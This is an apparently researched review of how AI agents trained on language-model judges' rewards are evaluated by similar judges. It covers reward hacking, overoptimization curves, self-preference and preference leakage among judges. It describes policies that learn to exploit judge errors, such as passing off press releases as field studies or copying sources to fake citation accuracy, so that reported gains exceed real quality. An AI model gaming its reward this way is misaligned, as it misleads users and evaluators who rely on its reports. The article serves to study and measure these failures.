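# Evaluating judge-trained AI agents with similar AI judges: how much of the reported improvement do independent experts confirm?

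## How an agent can be trained and tested by nearly the same judge

A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare another model's outputs. Developers of AI agents use such judges twice. During training, the judge's scores are the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm shifts it toward the attempts that scored well. After training, developers use a judge's scores on a set of test questions as evidence that the agent has improved. Both uses are common for models that write essays, fiction and other prose, and for deep-research agents, which search, read sources and write a long cited report in answer to a question.

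The training judge's scores serve as the agent's reward, and the evaluation judge's scores are the published result. The two judges are often the same model, closely related models, or different models using the same criteria. An agent that has learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes can therefore exploit them again in the test, and its higher scores look like real improvement. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a research agent needs to know how much this problem, called circular evaluation, inflates the scores. Measuring that requires independent experts to assess how much the agent improved after training.

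### Why a model supplies the reward

A short script can often check a model's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing the final number with the known answer, or check a program the model wrote by running it against tests. In *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that rewards based on such checks work well for questions with one short answer but poorly for open-ended ones. Two good reports on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad report may contain every expected keyword.

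*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which describes an openly released deep-research agent, gives two reasons why a reward for long reports is hard to define. People rarely spell out everything they want from a long answer, so a fixed list of criteria misses part of it. Checking the claims also often takes recent outside information that no model holds in memory. Fiction may have no claims to check, which leaves only a good reader's judgment of whether the piece works.

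A training run produces too many reports for skilled people to grade. Shao and colleagues trained for 4,000 steps, sampling eight reports for each of 32 questions at every step, or about a million reports in total. Grading at this scale takes a lot of computing even when the judge is a model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 32 graphics processors to train its agents and another 192 to run the judge.

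The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one and adds up to a score. Shao and colleagues argue that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases than a request for an overall impression would. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that any biases the judge has, such as a preference for long answers, feed directly into the reward. This allows reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Both points can be true, because a rubric narrows the judge's discretion but training can still exploit whatever discretion is left.

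### One turn of the training loop

An invented example is the question "Do heat pumps save money for households in cold climates?" Before training, a rubric writer, usually another language model, drafts the criteria. The model in training, called the policy, then receives the question, searches, reads and writes a report. The software runs the policy several times with some randomness so that the reports differ. The training judge receives the question, one report and one criterion at a time, and returns 0, 0.5 or 1. For four reports, the result might look like this.

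| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how efficiency falls as the outdoor temperature drops | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compares running costs with gas and with plain electric heating | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cites at least two field studies of occupied homes | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows how the answer depends on local energy prices | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
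| Presents a manufacturer's figure as an independent measurement | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Rubric score** | | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| **Advantage** | | +0.14 | +1.51 | −1.24 | −0.41 |

The score uses Shao and colleagues' formula, which multiplies each grade by its weight, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Report A gets (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 10, or 0.65. Other projects use different scales. The judge in *Grad2Reward* (2026) grades each criterion only as true or false, while the one in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a whole number from 0 to 4. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) started with three grades and cut them to two, because strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, about what counted as "partially satisfied".

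The last row of the table comes from group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which computes each report's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the report's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then makes the model more likely to produce text like the above-average reports and less likely to produce text like the below-average ones, while limiting how much each update can change the model. Some developers prefer an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which adds a second network to estimate how promising each intermediate step is. The Step-DeepResearch team chose it for that reason, though the reward still comes from a judge's score on the finished report.

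Suppose that the two "field studies" in report A are really press releases, and the judge missed this. The update then makes reports like A slightly more likely. A correct score of 0.45, which is below the group's average, would have made them less likely. One such mistake has little effect, but if the judge makes it every time, thousands of training steps can teach the policy to present press releases as field studies.

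Real training runs are more complicated. In DR Tulu, the rubric changes during training. At each step, GPT-4.1 compares the new reports and writes new criteria, including negative ones that penalize tricks it finds, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. Shao and colleagues also add smaller rewards for searching, formatting and citing. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, still scores the reports, and the new criteria come from a larger model in the same family.

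After training, the developer gives the same unseen questions to the policy and to the base model, which is the same model before the judged training. An evaluation judge scores both sets of reports, and the difference is the judge-reported gain. For DR Tulu, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6. On one of them, ResearchQA, the score rose from 68.5 to 75.7, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that had supplied the reward. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash judged two others. The score rose from 72.3 to 88.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, a test of literature synthesis, and from 39.0 to 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench.

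So the largest of these three gains came from the outside judge. This is limited evidence, since the benchmarks measure different things and ScholarQA-CS2 gives credit for citations, which the training rewarded directly. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a shared judge always produces the larger gain.

### Where the test overlaps with the training

The overlap is plainest when the same model fills both roles. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the same dated version of GPT-4o, with the same grading template, supplied the reward for factual questions and later graded the SimpleQA benchmark. This is an even closer overlap than in DR Tulu. The judge only had to compare a short answer with a known one, which limits the harm, but the paper still warns that weak judges can pass long, wrong answers as correct. Grading a report of several thousand words depends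 far more on the judge's own preferences.

The training and test judges can also be different models from one family. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define a family by shared architecture and heavily overlapping training data, and expect its members to have correlated preferences. The policy may belong to the same family. Lv and colleagues used a large Qwen model to score reports from an agent built on a smaller Qwen model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where models are trained to write research plans, the training judge is a frozen copy of the initial policy.

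Shao and colleagues also trained a version with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started, replacing the GPT models as both judge and rubric writer. After 1,000 steps this version had gained 4.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 for the version with GPT judges. If GPT-4.1-mini gave higher scores to the agent it had helped to train, the Qwen-judged version should have trailed by more on ResearchQA than on the benchmarks with a Gemini judge. It trailed by 1.0 point on ResearchQA, and by 1.0 on DeepResearch Bench and 0.5 on ScholarQA-CS2, which both use a Gemini judge. With single runs and differences this small, the comparison does not settle whether the shared judge helped.

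The overlap between training and test judges is less visible when a smaller judge is trained to imitate a larger one to reduce cost. Checking every criterion with a large model takes dozens of calls per report, so Step-DeepResearch used a strong model to score a set of reports and trained a smaller judge to reproduce those scores and explanations. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a training toolkit, similarly uses a compact distilled classifier during training and the full judge for evaluation on held-out tasks. If the small judge learned from the full judge, it has probably inherited many of the full judge's errors, and the agent is then tested by the model those errors came from.

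Training and evaluation can use overlapping rubrics even when their judges differ. In the research-plan work, Llama-4-Maverick extracts the rubrics from published papers, and the fraction of criteria satisfied goes into both the training reward and the evaluation score. In Step-DeepResearch, a strong model writes the criteria first and then a question to fit them. Projects also reuse grading instructions, as when *DEEPRUBRIC* adapts DR Tulu's judge prompt.

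Before reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's base model was also trained on about 16,000 worked examples, most of them from GPT-5, a relative of the GPT-4.1-mini judge. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias preference leakage, in which a judge overrates a model that has picked up the style of the judge's relatives, and they found it in most of the model pairs they tested. The overlap probably inflates the measured gain from reinforcement learning less than it inflates the scores themselves, because the model had already absorbed the style and the bias therefore raises the scores from before and after alike. The bias does not cancel out this way in a comparison with another developer's agent.

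Using an evaluation judge from an unrelated model family removes much of the overlap between training and testing. The agent no longer earns points from errors peculiar to the training judge, its family or, if the judge was distilled, its parent model. It also stops earning points for a style that only related judges score highly. But the rubric is unchanged, so any gaps in it remain. The heat-pump rubric, for example, has no criterion for the price of buying and installing the pump. A report that never mentions this price can get full marks from any judge, although a household asking whether a heat pump would save money would want to know it. Mistakes that all current models tend to make also remain.

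*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its results with a reference panel of three strong judges that are never used for training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reference verdict on each criterion is their unanimous consensus. The panel uses the same prompts, rubrics and arithmetic as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores must come from the judges and cannot expose a fault in the rubric. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the same caution about its own check, in which a stronger judge from another model family grades the policy's answers alongside the training judge every 20 steps.

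### Scores, comparisons and judging without the rubric

The judge in the heat-pump example works pointwise, meaning it scores each report without reference to the others. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces rubric scoring to the G-Eval method, and pairwise judging of chat models, by both people and models, to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. *AgentTune* has a mixed mode that puts all attempts into one prompt and makes the judge rank them without ties. This suits GRPO, because it only uses differences within the group.

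A rubric-free judge chooses the better answer overall without seeing the rubric, so the report that ignored the purchase price can lose. The judge's own preferences still affect its choice, and this format alone may not make it agree much more with people. Lv and colleagues tested GPT-5 on pairs of research reports that human raters had already compared. Without a question-specific rubric, GPT-5 agreed with the raters on 60.3% of pairs when it scored each report separately and on 59.9% when it compared the two directly. Guessing would give 50%. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had kept only the two best candidate reports for each question.

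### Which people count as experts

"Human evaluation" covers people with very different qualifications. Crowd raters are members of the public. Some are recruited online, and others are visitors to Chatbot Arena who vote on answers to their own questions. They can say which report they prefer, but most of them cannot judge whether a report's account of, for example, heat-pump field trials is correct.

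People with research experience can follow an argument and check a citation, but they may not know the topic. The 16 "experts" in the study by Lv and colleagues fit this description. Each held at least a master's degree, and they rotated across questions on law, health, science, business and the arts. At least three people judged each pair, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. A matched domain expert, such as a building engineer for the heat-pump question, works on the subject of the report and is the person most likely to notice the press releases.

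Experts in the relevant field are scarce, so developers often have them write the scoring criteria and have a model apply them. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* had law and finance specialists write 20 questions each, with rubrics, and then scored the reports automatically. On general topics, trained evaluators compared reports without knowing which system had written them, but they only had to verify the key conclusions because checking everything would have taken too long. Shao and colleagues built 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants from specialists' annotations, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. An expert's rubric is better than a model's guess at one, but it covers only what the expert thought of in advance, and a model still decides whether the report meets it.

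The expert-reported gain is the improvement over the base model that qualified people find when they compare or rate the same outputs the judge scored. The cleanest way to measure it would be to give matched experts unlabelled reports on the same questions from before and after training, then compare their verdicts with the judge's.

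## Why shared errors inflate a measured gain

A judge's score mixes the worth of a report with whatever else the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* expresses this as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything that raises the score without improving quality, such as a flattering tone or a report's praise of itself. Noise is random variation in grading, and most of it averages out over a large set of test questions. Reward hacking here means that average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. Bias can inflate a reported gain well before then, because it can grow while quality is also improving.

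The paper applies this equation to a single judge. The extension to two judges below is an inference from the equation, not one of the paper's results.

### Two judges and one exploited feature

Suppose training changes the true quality of an agent's reports by ΔQ and some other feature, such as the number of claims, by Δf. The training judge gives that feature weight b, and the evaluation judge gives it weight b′. The training judge's average score then rises by ΔQ + b·Δf, and the evaluation judge's rises by ΔQ + b′·Δf, so the bias in the measured gain is b′·Δf. If training changes several features, the bias is the sum of these products. Evaluation is circular when b′ is similar to b on the features that training changed.

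Suppose the training judge gives 8 extra points for the exploited feature. The table shows the gain that different evaluation judges would measure for an agent whose quality rose by 2 points and for one whose quality fell by 3 points.

| Evaluation judge's weight on the feature | Reported gain, quality up 2 | Reported gain, quality down 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the training judge's | 10 | 5 |
| Half the training judge's | 6 | 1 |
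| Zero | 2 | −3 |
| A quarter of the training judge's, as a penalty | 0 | −5 |

When both judges have identical weights, four fifths of the 10-point gain is bias. In the right-hand column, the agent has become worse, yet a judge with only half the training judge's bias still gives it a slightly higher score. The last row shows that a judge that penalizes the feature can hide a real gain, so a low score from an outside judge doesn't prove that the agent failed to improve. These results assume that the weights are constant and that both judges use the same scale. Real biases are less regular. For instance, a judge may reward extra claims only up to some number.

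If the training judge measures a gain of 10 points and the evaluation judge measures 6, the 4-point difference must be bias that the judges do not share. The other 6 points could be 2 points of quality and 4 of shared bias, or all quality, and the scores cannot distinguish these cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judge scores alone can never expose an error that all the judges share, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding a shared error requires an outside measure of quality. A single stronger judge is only a partial solution, because its own mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the judges it is checking.

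### Does a fixed bias cancel out?

One reply is that a judge's bias should cancel when the same judge scores the agent before and after training. *Rubric Dropout* uses a version of this argument to defend its outside judge. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot explain why one judge's scores fall during training while another's rise.

A judge that gives every report 5 points too many doesn't change the measured gain, because it adds 5 to the average both before and after training. But a fixed scoring rule can inflate the gain if training makes the agent trigger it more often. Suppose the judge always adds 8 points for a summary table. If 10% of the base model's reports have such a table and 90% of the trained agent's do, the rule adds 0.8 points to the average before training and 7.2 points after it, which inflates the gain by 6.4 points. *Rubric Dropout*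 acknowledges that its conclusions would hold if the outside judge had a constant bias, but not if the bias depended on what the model being trained writes.

Training also favours bias that does not cancel. GRPO only compares reports within a group, so an error common to all the reports on a question has no effect, and the policy can only exploit errors that differ between reports. Once training has made overrated reports more common, those errors also affect the before-and-after comparison.

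Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how well an unchanged judge's errors cancel. The study covered 35 public configurations of a coding agent and their proposed fixes for 250 software issues. Three language-model judges decided whether each fix worked, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the software's own tests. Across 20 pairs of older and newer versions, the judged gain exceeded the tested gain by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 4.2). For one pair, the tested change was −0.4 points, but the judged gain was 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini and 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol. A likely reason is that the judges accepted failed fixes from stronger agents more often than those from weaker agents, even on the same issue. Li did not train the agents against these judges, so the 2.8-point average is weak evidence of how large the effect would be after such training.

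Judge errors can also shrink a measured gain. If a judge accepted 85% of correct fixes and 45% of wrong ones, whichever agent wrote them, it would report a real improvement of 10 points as 4. In Li's data, this kind of shrinkage offset part of the inflation, which would otherwise have averaged 6.8 points.

Correcting the new version's score with judge error rates measured on the old version can make the comparison less accurate. When Li tried this, the average error in the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction works only if the old error rates still hold, and it magnifies any mismatch. Asking experts to grade only the base model's reports would probably fail for the same reason.

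### What optimization adds to ordinary error

Many of a judge's errors offset one another in a plain average, but not when outputs are chosen by their scores. If eight reports are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the top-scoring report will on average look about 7 points better than it is. With 1,000 reports, the overstatement is about 16 points. Afrin and Shihab show that, for K candidates and an error variance of v, the expected overstatement from errors like these is at most √(2v log K), which grows slowly but without limit as K increases.

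Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times. Random errors push the policy in no consistent direction over those steps, but the effect of the judge's consistent errors, such as missing the press releases in the heat-pump example, builds up.

Training also makes the agent's reports less like the ones on which people checked the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the examples a scoring model learned from, it may keep rewarding length past the point where length helps. So a judge that agrees well with people about ordinary reports may agree much less well about reports from an agent trained on its scores.

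### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect systematically. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single preference score. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

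The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the top-scoring one, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in gold score over the initial model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have shifted from the initial model's. The constants α and β describe the early gain and the later loss. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its initial value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it returns to its initial value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions held up to 60,000. Larger reward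 models and more training data both reduced the decline.

Random error alone cannot produce this curve. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any increase in score reflects better quality, so quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The formulas also imply that the judge's score overstates the gain even before the peak, while the model is still improving.

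Later work supports both the rise and the fall of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived the early square-root rise from theory and showed that the amount of preference data limits how far the rise can go. *Rubric Dropout* found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards, which are closer to those used for research agents.

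Each of these studies used a model's judgments as a proxy for true quality: GPT-4 in the 2024 work, a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the study by Aouad and colleagues, and a stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout*. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) avoids this weakness by using school mathematics problems with known answers. There too, the reward from language-model evaluators kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. None of these studies based the curve on expert ratings of long reports.

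### Why a different judge may make the same mistakes

Replacing the evaluation judge helps only if the new judge gives less weight to the exploited feature. That is far from certain, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer.

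*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern among judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), three such judges carry as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.8. The errors of three Google Gemini models had a correlation of 0.42 on the same pairs, so choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent.

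The 0.56 may be somewhat too high, because when judges are right more than 90% of the time, a few wrong reference labels would make all of them appear to err together. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately wrong labels made little difference to their estimate for ten open-weight judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own.

The causes of shared errors are also uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of rubric judge. It lists three possible reasons, which its data could not separate: overly literal reading of the criteria, conventions that the rubric leaves unstated, and similar training. It is also unsafe to assume which features the judges overrate. Length is the most commonly suspected feature, but *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured very little length bias in 21 judges under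 one pairwise prompt. A useful check would measure how the evaluation judge responds to the features that training changed.

Training against several judges has the same problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that using groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group shared some errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

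### Why experts are independent but not infallible

The two-judge equation also applies to people. A panel of experts that favours a confident tone will overstate the improvement if training has made the agent sound more confident. If long reports annoy the experts, they may understate it. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, an error that Gao's experiment could not capture. Li cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept the trained model's wrong outputs. Experts also disagree with one another. In a set of web-agent runs that Li reanalysed, two experts gave the same verdict on success or failure in 89% of the 84 cases both had judged.

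"Independent" therefore means only that the experts' errors are largely unrelated to the errors that shaped the reward. This independence is a matter of degree, because judge models have usually learned from human preferences and may have picked up some human biases. The overlap in errors is probably largest with crowd raters who go by general impression, and smallest with matched experts who open a report's sources and find information the training judge never had.

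## Do judges favour models related to themselves?

A judge may overrate text that resembles its own writing. If a GPT judge does this, an agent can score higher by learning to sound more like GPT. Many researchers have looked for this bias, mostly in models that had not been trained against the judge being tested.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models and people. A model can show self-preference without recognizing the text as its own. Family preference is a judge's tendency to score outputs from its own model family higher than their quality warrants.

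### Separating bias from quality

A judge may prefer related models' answers simply because those answers are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's every time, and that early tests could have counted this as bias.

Tasks with known answers let researchers separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such tasks and found that harmful self-preference persists, particularly on questions that the judge itself gets wrong. This is a bad sign for research reports, since developers often want a judge to assess work that it could not do well itself.

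*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for self-preference on open-ended questions, which have no answer key, by comparing each judge's choices with the combined verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. That was more often than the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers (50.0%) but less often than the three other models did (54.5%), so Qwen slightly underrated its own work. Much smaller models overrated theirs relative to the combined verdict, by 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The combined verdict matched human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, and comparing judges with it cannot detect a preference that all the models share.

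Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then judged the answers. Three trained annotators also rated each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The researchers fitted a regression to the judges' scores, which in simplified form is

judge score = a + b × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative) + error

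The terms a and b account for judges that are more lenient than people or less sensitive to quality, so γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges generally overrated answers from other models in their families too. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated the self-preference at roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a bias this small could change the order of the leading models.

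The estimates hardly changed when the researchers controlled for length, or when they replaced the human ratings with scores from judges in unrelated families. But the annotators often disagreed (their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Noisy ratings correct only partly for quality, so γ and λ may include some of a better model's real advantage. The annotators were also not specialists in the subjects of the prompts.

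### Comparing judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers do better with a related judge than with unrelated judges, a comparison that doesn't need a quality score. A judge from each of four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model in that family, so no judge saw its own answers.

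The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's answers were weaker, receiving 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three would mix bias with how good each family's answers are. It would make Qwen look heavily biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi look unbiased, at −0.4.

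All four same-family lifts were positive, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaging 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). To check quality, two researchers with graduate training in language technology compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 266. Adding their shared verdicts to the analysis did not shrink the same-family effect.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Across 72 reasonable ways of analysing the data, the estimate ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. One reason is that swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' verdict in 55.4% of cases. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

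They also tested whether judges favour their relatives' answers because those answers are more predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to their relatives' answers as to other answers. With quality, length and style held constant, belonging to the same family as the judge raised the odds of the judge's support by about 35% (a coefficient of 0.299). With predictability also held constant, the increase fell to about 12% (0.116).

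This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, because something else could make a related model's text both more predictable and more likely to be preferred by the judge. If predictability is the cause, family membership is only a rough proxy for the risk, because an agent from any family could raise its score by learning to write text that its judge can easily predict.

### Judges that show no preference, or the reverse

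Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as almost equal. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74.1% of the time, but chose a given answer in both orders only 43.4% of the time when comparing two equally good answers from other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own answers, with corresponding figures of 19.3% and 42.2%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overrated its own in *Play Favorites*.

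The two studies used different methods, so the change of model may not explain the reversal. Yang and colleagues' results also depend on which answers the outside judges consider equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro underrate one model's answers, that model will seem to favour itself even if it rates them correctly.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from judges' scores and found no family effect for Sarvam, Qwen or Llama judges. The largest of the three differences was 0.035 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant.

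Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to comment on stories, and used larger models from the same families as evaluation judges. The reward came from separate models fitted to human ratings, so the small models had not been trained against these judges. Compared with the average of the other two judges, the win rate each judge gave to models from its own family was 3.80 points higher for Gemma, 2.63 points higher for Llama and 2.78 points lower for Qwen.

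Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between judges. The Gemma judge also gave Llama models a win rate 5.07 points lower than the other judges did, a bigger difference than any of the three family effects. Most judges with a measurable family preference favour related models, but there are enough exceptions that a developer cannot assume the direction of an untested judge's preference.

### Preference leakage

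A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model, the student, learned its style from the answers of a teacher related to the judge. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the teacher and the judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

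To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used versions without earlier instruction training, because that training might already have introduced another model's style. Students built from the same base model therefore differed only in their teacher. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

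On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. Both judges saw the same answers, so the 18.3-point gap must come from the judges, though it does not show how much each one contributed. The study's preference leakage score compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of both judges' win rates for that student. It calculates the percentage by which the judge's own rate is higher, then averages the results for the two judges. Here the score is 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched, it roughly equals the gap between the judges in percentage points.

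Averaged over both question sets, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both kinds of student. The next table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students changed with the relation between teacher and judge.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
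| Same model | 23.6% |
| One inherits from the other | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The last figure may be low partly because that test used older and weaker judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. DR Tulu belongs somewhere in the two family rows because it used GPT-5 examples and a GPT-4.1-mini judge.

The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers, but a small classifier told the three kinds of student apart with 82.4% accuracy. Part of the bias comes from the answers' distinctive style, since the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove it. On a separate set of human-labelled pairs, telling the judge to be impartial did not help, but adjusting its verdicts with held-out examples cut the measured bias by more than half.

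Li and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, in which each student learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying the teacher's answers. The score was only 5.2%. This is the closest of their experiments to training against a judge, and it suggests that learning a judge's preferences transfers less of the judge's style than copying its text. But the teachers ranked a fixed pair of answers for each prompt, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new ones.

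### Using a second model to correct the first

A model from another family might catch a judge's biases. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting misleading cues, so its results concern judge bias in general and not family preference. Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions containing a cue that pointed to one of the options. A second model, the auditor, then read the question and Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for each kind of cue.

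| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert endorsement | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen alone) | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

GPT-4o was the best auditor for the first three cues, although using no auditor worked better for irrelevant remarks. When the cue was the user's opinion, GLM-5 raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while GPT-4o lowered it slightly. GPT-4o itself tends to agree with users, and it got only 59.5% of these questions right when it answered alone.

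However, a model can resist a cue and still audit poorly. Kimi-K2.5 got 87.5% of the majority-opinion questions right on its own but only 40.0% as an auditor, so it must have replaced many of Qwen's correct answers with wrong ones. An auditor has to recognize the particular error and leave correct answers alone, and how well each model did this varied by cue.

Which model was the better auditor also depended on the task. When the models chose between two answers instead of picking a factual option, GPT-4o was better than GLM-5 even for the user's opinion.

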